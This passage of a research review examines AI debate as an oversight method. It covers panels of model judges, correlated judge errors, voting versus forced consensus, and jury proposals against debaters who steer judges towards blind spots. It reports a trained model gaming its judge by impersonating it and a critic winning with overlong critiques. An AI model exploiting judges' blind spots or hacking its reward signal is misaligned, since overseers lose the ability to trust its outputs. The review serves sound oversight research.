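The votes before the debate support this. In the uniform three-judge discussion panels, grounded judges were right 91.2% of the time at that stage and erroneous judges 10.9%. If judges in the voting panels were about as accurate, we can compare the observed votes with what independent judges and solid blocks would have produced:

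| Panel | Independent judges | Solid blocks | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grounded, 1 erroneous | 85% | 91% | 89% |
| 1 grounded, 2 erroneous | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| 4 grounded, 3 erroneous | 77% | 91% | 88% |
| 3 grounded, 4 erroneous | 29% | 11% | 17% |

The observed figures are closer to the blocks in every row. This could be partly because some claims are harder than others, but a panel of seven still seems to have amounted to little more than one judge of each kind, with the researchers choosing which would win. Using different models would help only to a limited extent, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel from seven model families provided about two independent votes.

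### What the votes achieved

| Uniform panels | Before debate | After debate | After debate, grounded majority | After debate, erroneous majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three judges | 50.5% | 53.8% | 95.5% | 12.1% |
| Weighted vote, three judges | 52.5% | 55.3% | 95.5% | 15.2% |
| Majority vote, seven judges | 52.5% | 56.3% | 91.9% | 20.7% |
| Weighted vote, seven judges | 63.1% | 62.1% | 81.3% | 42.9% |

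After the debate, the majority vote was right in 13 more of the 396 three-judge panels, and the weighted vote in 11 more. Neither gain was significant. By contrast, changing the belief of one of the three judges shifted the majority vote's accuracy by 83 percentage points. On average, all these panels did worse than a single Claude Sonnet 4 judge with no assigned belief, which was right 79% of the time after the debate.

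After the debate, panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, with either kind of vote or after panel discussion. The largest difference was in the weighted vote, where panels of seven scored 62.1% and panels of three scored 55.3% (p = 0.24 after correction). Before the debate, the seven-judge weighted vote was clearly more accurate, at 63.1% against 52.5% (p = 0.002).

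This early lead probably comes from the weighting. The human panels had used raw confidence, but Carro and colleagues rescaled the models' confidences first, as in *ReConcile*. On a panel of three, a lone judge can overrule the other two only with more than twice their average weight. On a panel of seven, three judges can overrule four if their average weight is just over a third higher, so a confident minority wins far more often than on a panel of three.

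Overruling the majority helped on balance with these judges. Compared with the plain vote, the seven-judge weighted vote after the debate was right on 44 more panels with an erroneous majority and 21 fewer with a grounded majority. Judges were slightly more confident in correct answers, which added 3.5 points in a regression on confidence after the debate. Answers that matched the assigned belief added 10.0.

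One explanation for the 3.5 points is that the model retained some correct information despite its assigned belief, and the weights reflected some of it. A judge that was sincerely mistaken would not have that information.

Judges with the false belief tended to be more confident when they were wrong. When one correct and one incorrect answer were paired at random, the correct one had the higher confidence in only 10% to 37% of cases for these judges, compared with 83% to 89% for grounded judges. Weighting the votes of judges with the false belief by confidence would therefore favour the wrong answer even more strongly than a plain vote.

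### What forced agreement cost

Telling three judges to agree made them less accurate. A majority vote on their verdicts after the debate would have been right in 49.0% of panels, but the answer they agreed on after discussion was right in 44.0% (p = 0.022). Nearly all of the loss came from the 188 panels with a grounded majority, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Twenty of these panels lost a correct answer and none gained one. Accuracy barely changed in panels with an erroneous majority, from 7.6% to 8.1%.

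However, some of the loss may come from the scoring. In 4.1% of panels, or about 16, the judges failed to agree, and the researchers counted these panels as wrong. They did not report how many of them had a correct majority before the discussion. If all 16 did, going back to that majority would raise the final figure from 44.0% to 48.2%, almost as high as before the discussion. If none did, the whole loss came from panels that agreed on a wrong answer. The difference matters to an overseer, who can refer a question to a person when the panel can't agree but gets no warning when it agrees on a wrong answer.

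The last prompt also makes the judges' final answers ambiguous. Each judge had to report what all the judges had agreed on, with "no agreement reached" as one of the options. A judge that was still unconvinced could report the majority's answer just because the panel seemed to have settled on it.

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting works better than seeking consensus. Final accuracy was 53.8% for majority voting and 44.0% for forced agreement, a significant difference. But about half of that gap existed before discussion began. After the debate, the majority verdict was right in only 49.0% of the panels that were about to discuss, although they used the same model, claims and beliefs as the voting panels, with only slightly different instructions. The fall from 49.0% to 44.0% is better evidence against forced agreement because it compares the same panels before and after discussion.

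Agreement has worked better in other settings. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three agents running the same Llama 3 model answered questions together, without separate debaters. On average, consensus rules beat voting by 2.8 percentage points on three knowledge tests, but voting won by 13.2 points on three reasoning tests. Carro's claims are closer to the knowledge tests, so consensus should have done well on them.

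The assigned beliefs may explain the difference. In the study by Kaesberg and colleagues, no agent was told to hold a false view, so the agents could catch each other's mistakes. In Carro's panels, at least one judge usually had to abandon its instructions before the panel could agree, and the correct side had no particular advantage in persuading the other to do so. The length of the discussion may also matter. Kaesberg's consensus groups usually agreed within one or two rounds, and in a separate test on one set of questions, longer discussions before a vote slightly reduced accuracy.

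Free discussion did not significantly change the accuracy of individual judges in Carro and colleagues' uniform panels. Accuracy went from 50.5% to 50.0% in panels of three and from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven.

### Which judges gave way

In uniform panels of three, judges tended to move towards the majority. During free discussion, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001).

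Such conformity improves accuracy if the majority is usually right, but in these panels it was right only about half the time. The result then depends on whether correct or incorrect minorities give way more often. Carro and colleagues counted both, for the uniform panels and for mixed panels made up of different models:

| Panel | Grounded minority judges who gave up the correct answer | Erroneous minority judges who adopted it |
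|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive, which could challenge debate's premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The evidence for this is weak. In uniform panels of three, 51 of 198 correct minority judges switched, compared with 35 of 198 incorrect ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.14, or 0.55 after correction). Taking the judges' confidence into account gave p = 0.028, which rose to 0.22 after correction.

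The evidence for a difference between uniform and mixed panels is stronger, at least with seven judges, where mixing the panel significantly changed which side gave way more often (p < 0.001). With three judges, the pattern was similar but not significant after correction (p = 0.21). Unlike debaters, the judges in these discussions were not rewarded for winning, and they were prompted to look for points of agreement as well as disagreement.

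The researchers also did not test how many judges would have changed their answers without any discussion. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, included such a control in an experiment without debaters, in which seven models from different providers judged whether computer programs were correct. The judges first gave independent verdicts, then decided again after seeing each other's verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning.

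After one round in which the judges saw each other's answers, the share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Shu then asked the judges to look carefully a second time without seeing anything from the others. On the programs that allowed a comparison, the second look alone produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. It changed about as many verdicts as seeing the other judges' answers did.

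The other judges' answers did affect the direction of the changes. When judges saw real answers, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority they had been shown, compared with 89.5% when Shu showed them random verdicts with stock justifications.

Some of Carro's minority judges would therefore probably have changed their answers if the researchers had only asked them again. A judge who disagrees with the rest of the panel may well be less sure from the start, and the minority judges who switched had reported lower confidence than those who did not (77.8 against 80.8). A condition in which each judge reconsidered alone would show how much of the 25.1% came from the discussion.

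Shu's results also suggest that discussion can remove useful dissent, a drawback that accuracy does not measure. Before the exchange, the panel's majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously. An overseer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore record the verdicts before the judges confer. These figures cover only 291 of the original 600 programs. For most of the others, at least one judge's answer was unreadable in some round, and this happened more often when the panel had been closely divided.

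### Panels of different models

The mixed panels drew their judges at random from five models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge received a persona with five demographic attributes, such as religion and political affiliation, in addition to its true or false belief.

In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of individual judges from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Accuracy fell in the uniform panels, and the difference between the two changes was 8.9 points (p < 0.001). Mixed panels of three rose from 59.5% to 63.1%, which was not significant after correction. Judges in the mixed panels of seven had been right 61.3% of the time before reading the debate, so about half of their gain from discussion only recovered accuracy they had lost during the debate.

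Carro and colleagues note that they varied the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which helped. Judging by the accuracies before the debate, the personas probably weakened the false belief. The averages for the two kinds of mixed three-judge panel imply that judges with the false belief were right about 28% of the time, compared with 11% in uniform panels. When the five models judged alone with the false belief and no persona, their accuracies ranged from 4% to 18%, so mixing models alone could not have raised the average to 28%.

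Mixed panels may therefore have succeeded because their judges held false beliefs loosely, which should make judges easier to correct whether or not the panel contains different models. Their higher accuracy also means that the majority was right more often, so simply conforming to the majority would have raised accuracy too. Testing uniform panels with personas, and mixed panels without them, would separate these explanations.

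The researchers never tested voting with mixed panels, where it had the best chance of helping, but their figures allow a rough estimate for panels of three. After the debate, grounded judges in these panels were right about 97% of the time and erroneous judges about 22%. A majority vote would be right in about 67% of panels if the judges erred independently, and in about 60% if judges with the same belief always agreed. Individual judges were right 63% of the time after discussion, so a vote without discussion might have done as well or better with a third as many rounds. Checking this would take no new model runs, because the judges had already given verdicts before the discussion.

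## Panels of language models outside debate: how many independent votes they hold

Most debate experiments don't show how often two judges are wrong about the same debate, although this overlap largely determines how much a vote can help. Researchers who use language models to grade other models' work have measured it directly by giving many models the same items and comparing their mistakes. These judges read a question with an answer, or a pair of sentences, and nobody argues for either side.

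### Three small judges in place of a large one

In 2024 GPT-4 was the usual choice for grading language models' answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of three smaller models from different companies instead: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Running all three cost a seventh to an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

In their main test, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The panel decided by majority vote. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like Fleiss' kappa but measures agreement between two raters.

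| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on every dataset. It narrowly beat its best member on two datasets and lost to Haiku on HotpotQA. Much of its lead over GPT-4 has little to do with voting, because each small judge on its own already beat GPT-4 on the first two datasets. GPT-4's poor results were also partly due to its prompt, since an instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

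Another reason Verga and colleagues mixed companies was that models tend to overrate their own answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured a wider version of this bias with four families of open models. They held the answer's family fixed and changed the judge. Judges from the same family gave an answer 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, and changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Kenton and colleagues had suspected such a preference among their Gemini judges. This preference favours neither side when both debaters are copies of one model, as in many debate experiments, but it would matter in a debate between different models.

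### Nine models and a thousand items

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli gave the same items to nine models from seven families. For the main dataset, MNLI, the models judged whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 pairs, split equally among those with high, moderate and very low agreement between labellers.

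To measure the overlap, Kohli scored each judge 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right, then correlated these scores for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391. With this value, the formula for effective votes gives 2.18 votes, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31.

The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. If they had erred independently, all nine would have been right on about 29 of the 1,000 items, and they would almost certainly never have all been wrong on the same item. Instead, all nine were right on 290 items and all were wrong on 51.

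Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the number of independent votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy by almost three points. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made little difference.

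Human votes overlapped less than the models' votes did. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item carry between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. This fits the results from Carro and colleagues' human debate panels, where accuracy was close to what independent voting predicts. The comparison favours people, though, because their own votes set the answer key. If most of the hundred people misread a sentence the same way, their reading was counted as correct, and any model that read it properly was marked wrong.

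### Simulating judges who err independently

A correlation doesn't directly show how much accuracy a panel has lost. Kohli therefore simulated judges with the same individual strengths and weaknesses whose errors were independent of each other:

- The items went into three groups, according to how much people had disagreed about them.
- Within each group, Kohli counted how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct.
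- For every item, the simulation drew each judge's vote at random from these frequencies and took the majority, 10,000 times over.

A judge that often mislabels neutral pairs as contradictions on contested items still does so in the simulation, but its errors no longer fall on the same items as the other judges' errors. The simulation accounts for item difficulty because all the judges are less accurate on contested items.

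| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best member | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

SNLI uses the same task as MNLI but different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two explanations of a situation, and in RewardBench, between two answers to a request.

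On MNLI the real panel fell 22 points short of the simulated one. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of that gap to shared difficulty, or 13.5% when the items are split into ten groups instead of three. Those shares are probably too low, because disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of what models find hard. If people find a sentence pair easy but it misleads nearly every model, it still goes into the easy group, where the simulation gives each judge a good chance of getting it right. The cause of the gap affects what might improve the panel. New models will probably also fail on items that are themselves misleading, but errors that come from similar training might disappear with models trained differently.

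### Better weights and the best judge

Kohli also tried to close the gap with other voting rules. One rule estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement between judges, without an answer key. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap, the best result of any stable rule, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Another rule weighted each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers, which changed nothing on SNLI. A third rule, which used the correlations, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

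Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges goes further than these tests support. For judges who are right 84% and 75% of the time, weights proportional to accuracy are nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.75, while the logarithmic rule gives 1.66 and 1.10. Relying entirely on the best judge is also a weighting scheme, with a weight of 1 for that judge and 0 for the other eight, and it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI. Identifying the best judge requires known answers, but so did the rule that changed nothing.

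Comparing each panel with its best member also explains why the 2024 and 2026 studies seem to disagree. Kohli writes that Verga's group compared their panel with its average member, although they published figures for every member. Both panels clearly beat their average member. On MNLI, Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, against 67.5% for its average member, but it beat its best member by only 0.2 points. Whether a panel also beats its best member depends largely on how far ahead that member is. Verga's three judges were close in ability, while on SNLI one of Kohli's nine was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel, and the other eight mostly outvoted it when they disagreed with it.

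An overseer can only use the best judge after finding out which one it is. Picking one of Kohli's nine judges at random can be expected to give 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel is a better choice than a random pick. With a few hundred labelled items, the best judge may be easy to find. If two judges are right 84% and 78% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.35, the measured difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points on 100 items and 2.2 on 400. But the labelled items need to resemble the real ones. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can check, and for those there may be no suitable items to test judges on.

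### When every judge agrees

On MNLI, all nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one judge dissented, the panel was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a sign of accuracy, but a much weaker one than it would be if the nine votes were independent, since the simulated panel of independent judges was almost never wrong when it was unanimous.

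If an overseer accepted the unanimous verdicts and had a person check the rest, that person would see 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes but would have to read 681 items to find them. The overseer would accept the other 29 mistakes unchecked.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. Of the 51 items on which all nine judges were wrong, 36 came from the third of items that people disagreed about most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. The models also shared a tendency to find contradictions, and in 26 of the 51 cases they labelled the item a contradiction when most people did not.

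### Panels of nearly equal judges

A panel is most likely to beat its best member when all its members are about equally good. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested this case with small open models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges. The judges saw the reference answer and decided whether a model's solution to a problem was correct. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts. Phi-4 was the most accurate, at 89.55%, and the next four were within about 1.3 percentage points of it.

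The researchers formed all ten possible panels of three from these five models. The panels' majority votes were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time. The best panel beat Phi-4 by 0.06 points, or about 39 verdicts, but since it was the best of ten, this difference is not evidence of a real gain. Its three members averaged 89.27%, so majority voting added 0.34 points. Independent judges that good would have gained 7.5 points and reached 96.8%.

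Laddha and colleagues also had three judges deliberate over each solution, which they call debate, for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. The best group of different models was right 84.52% of the time, 3.29 points less than its strongest member alone. Two groups made up of copies of one model lost 0.69 and 0.77 points. The mixed group's larger loss may come partly from its weaker members, because the researchers compared the final verdict with the strongest judge and not with a vote before the discussion. The copies had no weaker model among them, though one ran at a temperature high enough to make its answers vary a good deal.

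### More judges, or different ones

Four months after Kohli's paper, Li, Yu and Li (2026) followed up in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* with 32 judges on the same three datasets of sentences. Counting errors as Kohli had, they found that the larger panel still held only 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes.

Li and colleagues got higher figures when they compared the share of judges who chose each label with the share of people who did, instead of scoring each verdict as right or wrong. On this measure, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. This measure suits questions on which people reasonably differ, but the earlier count of about two is more relevant to a debate with one correct answer.

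Their most encouraging result came from taking a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing one or two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. With the right swaps, the majority vote gained 0.1 to 1.1 points and the panel's errors became more varied, because the swaps removed strong models that repeated each other's mistakes. The gains may be partly luck, because for a panel of five the researchers tried 3,645 combinations and scored them on the same 1,000 items they used to choose among them. On that many items, a gain of 0.1 points is a single item. However, they found such gains again on the full datasets with six of the judges replaced. An overseer would need labelled items to find the right swaps, just as they would to find the best judge.

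*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared newer language models with a different type of model, the classifier Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight.

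### Overturning the majority

If better models aren't available for a panel, researchers could still try to detect when its majority is wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with three models that answered 1,754 questions, read each other's answers for two rounds and then voted. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them (25.5%).

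Independent judges would also produce outvoted correct answers like these, which the researchers attribute to correlated errors. If three judges, each with accuracy p, choose independently between two answers and split, the lone judge is right with probability 1 − p. For judges who are right three quarters of the time, the minority would be right in a quarter of splits.

He and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to side with the minority. It used features such as how many endorsements each side received, who had changed position, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised overall accuracy by 1.71 points. The researchers tuned the cut-off for each dataset on the same labelled results they reported. With one cut-off for all six datasets, the gain was at most 1.08 points.

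GPT-4o did worse when it read the whole exchange and chose the answer itself, the part of the experiment most like judging a debate. It overturned 164 majorities and was wrong in 94 of those cases, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. The classifier raised accuracy by overturning far fewer majorities.

Panels that give scores have a different weakness, since one absurd score can distort the average. If two judges score an answer 4 and a third gives it 0 because of a formatting error, the average is 2.7 but the median is 4. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaced the average with a version of the median for several scores at once. The change helped greatly when large, one-sided errors were inserted into the scores, but not when ordinary random noise was added. Unreadable outputs occurred naturally in 0.6% and 3.4% of cases on two of the paper's datasets. In a debate with two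 answers and an odd number of judges, the median probability always favours the same side as the majority vote, so a majority vote already has the median's protection against extreme scores.

### What may change when judges read a debate

None of these panels judged opposing arguments, so their correlations may not apply to debate. RewardBench is perhaps the closest task, because the judge chooses between two answers, and Kohli's panel had only 1.99 effective votes on it. But those answers don't respond to each other, and neither was written to expose the other's mistakes.

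A debate could make judges' errors overlap less or more. If most models share a misconception and the honest debater explains it well, some judges may drop it while others don't, so they no longer all make the same mistake. A persuasive false argument could instead lead judges who would otherwise have made unrelated mistakes to make the same one. The judges in the small-model study also had reference answers, so they only had to compare a solution with a correct one, whereas a debate judge has to work out which side to believe.

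Giving the same judges the same questions with and without a debate would show which effect is larger. Part of this may not require new verdicts, because Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same matches in their tournament. Comparing those verdicts debate by debate would show how much the models' errors overlap.

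## The proposal to use juries against judges' systematic errors

In the panel experiments, the researchers decided which claims the debaters argued about. A debater that is free to choose its arguments can look for claims that judges tend to get wrong. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed juries of people as a partial remedy in a 2026 seminar talk in Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* He also argued for juries in a 2026 paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues designed their panels partly to test this proposal.

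### Steering towards a blind spot

The worry is older than the term "judge hacking". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) already warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. It might also win with bribes or threats that it couldn't carry out, as long as the judge believed them. Voudouris is concerned with more ordinary mistakes, and his argument has six steps:

1. Judges make systematic errors, so there are claims they predictably get wrong.
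2. The debaters influence which claims the judge has to decide.
3. A capable debater can learn where the judge's blind spots are and steer the argument towards them.
4. A dishonest debater can therefore win even if the judge is right about most claims.
5. Jurors who err on different claims can outvote each other's mistakes, which leaves the debater fewer claims to exploit.
6. Jurors who share a bias can't do this, and a vote may make their error worse.

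The second step matters most in recursive debates. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes these as debates where the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones. If the judge rules on only one or a few of these, a single mistake can decide the debate.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a piece of software is ready for release. The software randomly gives each of 2,000 customers one of a million possible codes. The honest debater says that two customers will probably get the same code. This is true, with a probability of about 86%, because 2,000 customers form almost two million pairs. But 2,000 sounds small next to a million, and many people would expect no duplicates. The dishonest debater can concede everything else and let the outcome of the debate depend on this one claim.

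The honest debater can explain the pairs to the judge, so the attack works only if the judge stays wrong after hearing the explanation. The third step of the argument therefore conflicts with the original hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute. How many such claims exist, and how easily a debater can reach them, are empirical questions.

### Irving's model of human error

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) states the problem mathematically. In the theory of debate, a long computation would give a safe answer if someone ran all of it and asked people whenever it needed a human judgment. That would take too many resources, so the debaters take the judge through a small part of it.

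Irving treats the people as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer, though not always the same one. If H is noisy, asking the question enough times solves the problem, and putting it to a jury is one way to do that. But if H is systematically wrong about a question, the computation has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

His central assumption is that people don't make too many mistakes, although nobody knows where the mistakes are:

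$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here μ is a distribution of questions and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Irving changes the rules to make debate safe under this assumption. One debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overwrite the human answers to any questions that together make up at most a share ε of μ. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would survive any set of human errors of that size. In the software example, she couldn't rely only on people's intuition about duplicate codes and would need further evidence, perhaps a trial run that produced duplicates.

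Choosing μ is difficult. Suppose people are wrong about 100 of 10,000 everyday questions, or 1%. Debaters trained to win might put only those 100 questions to the judge, who would then be wrong every time, even though the 1% figure was accurate for everyday questions. Developers can always watch trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but they still have to assume that people answer those questions correctly.

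Irving also needs a way to stop Bob from rejecting more human answers than he is allowed to. Once the debate has a question, the developers take a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, and ask it which human answers it would reject. They test Cliff on questions sampled from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out a good strategy before the debate begins, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

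Two readers raised objections in the comments on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Wei Dai asked how experiments could establish ε when many important questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted this "isn't amazing", since it bases the safety margin on what keeps the system competitive.

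In Wei Dai's other objection, the judge can say whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could overwrite every one of them within his allowance. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her case without the judge. Irving's reply didn't address this example. Rejecting a true statement is safer than accepting a false one, but a protocol that often rejected true statements would be of little use.

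RogerDearnaley, the other commenter, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and some of these mistakes are mostly random while others are predictable. The distinction is important for juries because nine tired people will probably miss different things, but one flattering argument might sway all nine.

### Twenty claims to choose from

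A jury can be reliable on the average claim and still be easy to beat. Suppose each juror is wrong about 20% of claims. This figure is illustrative, and it falls between human judges' error rates for debate and consultancy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. If jurors err independently, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time with three jurors and about 2% of the time with nine.

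Now let the debater choose among 20 claims, and suppose that the jury's errors on them are independent. If the jury is wrong about a share m of claims, the chance that at least one of the 20 fools it is

$$1-(1-m)^{20}$$

| Jury | Wrong on an average claim | Fooled by at least one of 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| One juror | 20.0% | 98.8% |
| Three independent jurors | 10.4% | 88.9% |
| Nine independent jurors | 2.0% | 32.7% |
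| Nine jurors who sometimes all vote alike | 9.9% | 87.4% |
| Nine jurors with shared blind spots | 20.7% | 99.0% |

A jury that judges 98% of claims correctly can therefore be beaten about a third of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take 17 independent jurors, and if the debater could choose among 200 claims, even those 17 could be beaten about 40% of the time.

In the last two rows, nine jurors count as only about two independent votes, roughly what Kohli measured for nine language models outside debate. In the fourth row, all nine jurors give one shared verdict on 43.75% of claims and vote independently on the rest, which makes them hardly better than three independent jurors.

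In the fifth row, a quarter of the claims are blind spots. Each juror is wrong 65% of the time on these and 5% of the time on the rest, which is still about 20% overall. But the majority is wrong on 83% of the blind spots, which makes the jury slightly worse than one juror. The juries in the fourth and fifth rows both have about two effective votes, yet the fourth-row jury makes only about half as many mistakes.

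These percentages give the chance that a suitable claim exists, and the debater still has to find it. If the same jurors serve every time, the debater can learn even their individual quirks. If each debate gets new jurors drawn at random, the debater can learn only what share of the pool a claim is likely to fool. A claim that fools 40% of people would fool a majority of a nine-person jury 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single judge. A claim that fools 65% of people would fool a majority of the jury 83% of the time.

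A majority vote of randomly drawn jurors is therefore useful as long as the debater can't find a claim that fools more than half the pool. If the debater can find even one, the jury does worse than a single judge in the worst case, however well it does on average.

### What the proposal leaves open

Carro and colleagues write that Voudouris, Witte and Akata left open four questions about jury design: whether jurors' confidence is well calibrated, how diverse the jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the debate, and whether people and AI systems should serve together.

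In the duplicate codes example, calibration matters because weighting the votes produces the correct answer only if the jurors who are guessing realise it. Suppose one of nine jurors knows the relevant statistics and is 99% sure that duplicates are likely, while the other eight think they are unlikely. She loses a majority vote by eight to one. With logarithmic weights, her vote counts for 4.6. If the others are each 55% sure, their votes add up to only 1.6 and she wins. If they are each 80% sure, their votes add up to 11.1 and she loses.

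Whether the jury includes her depends on its diversity. Choosing people of different ages or nationalities wouldn't necessarily help, because they might all have the same intuition about the codes. If the jurors discussed the case, she could explain the arithmetic, but eight confident people could also talk her out of her answer. A language model on the jury would probably get the statistics right, but it might share other blind spots with the debating models.

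AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* covers similar questions about human supervision in general. It distinguishes between giving less weight to a person's less confident choices and giving less weight to people whose confidence is unreliable. AISI also asks whether people helped by weaker AI systems tend to ignore the help or follow it too readily.

In the first experiments from Carro and colleagues, weighting votes gained little over an ordinary majority vote when the judges were people, and discussion helped only in mixed panels of models. They acknowledge that these results describe the average case, because their debaters had to defend assigned claims. A worst-case test would let debaters search for the arguments that work best against one group of jurors, then try the same arguments on new jurors. If the arguments worked much less well on the new jurors, the first group's mistakes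 were largely specific to that group, but if they worked just as well, a larger jury from the same population would offer little protection.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

When a judge only advises someone, a wrong verdict causes one mistake. In training, a wrong verdict also makes the debater more likely to reuse the tactic that won, and the debater gets thousands of chances to find tactics that work. *When does debate help a weak judge* compares this to paying an expert according to how good the answer looks to a non-expert, which rewards the expert for being persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

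In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on maths problems. They used the known answers only to measure the results. The trained model wrote solutions, and a weaker model, which stayed unchanged, judged whether they were correct. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions but fewer were correct. The trained model had learned to insert remarks in which it impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments eventually shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

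In the debate condition, the model also learned to criticise solutions. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. But the critic could also hack the judge. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, it won on almost every problem by writing very long ones, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers think debate training probably produces such hacking by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

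The researchers sampled a single judge model's verdict eight times for each attempt and used the average as the reward, so a solver with six of the eight votes received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging makes the reward less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. The judge's preference for long critiques would therefore have raised the critic's expected reward as much with eight votes as with one.

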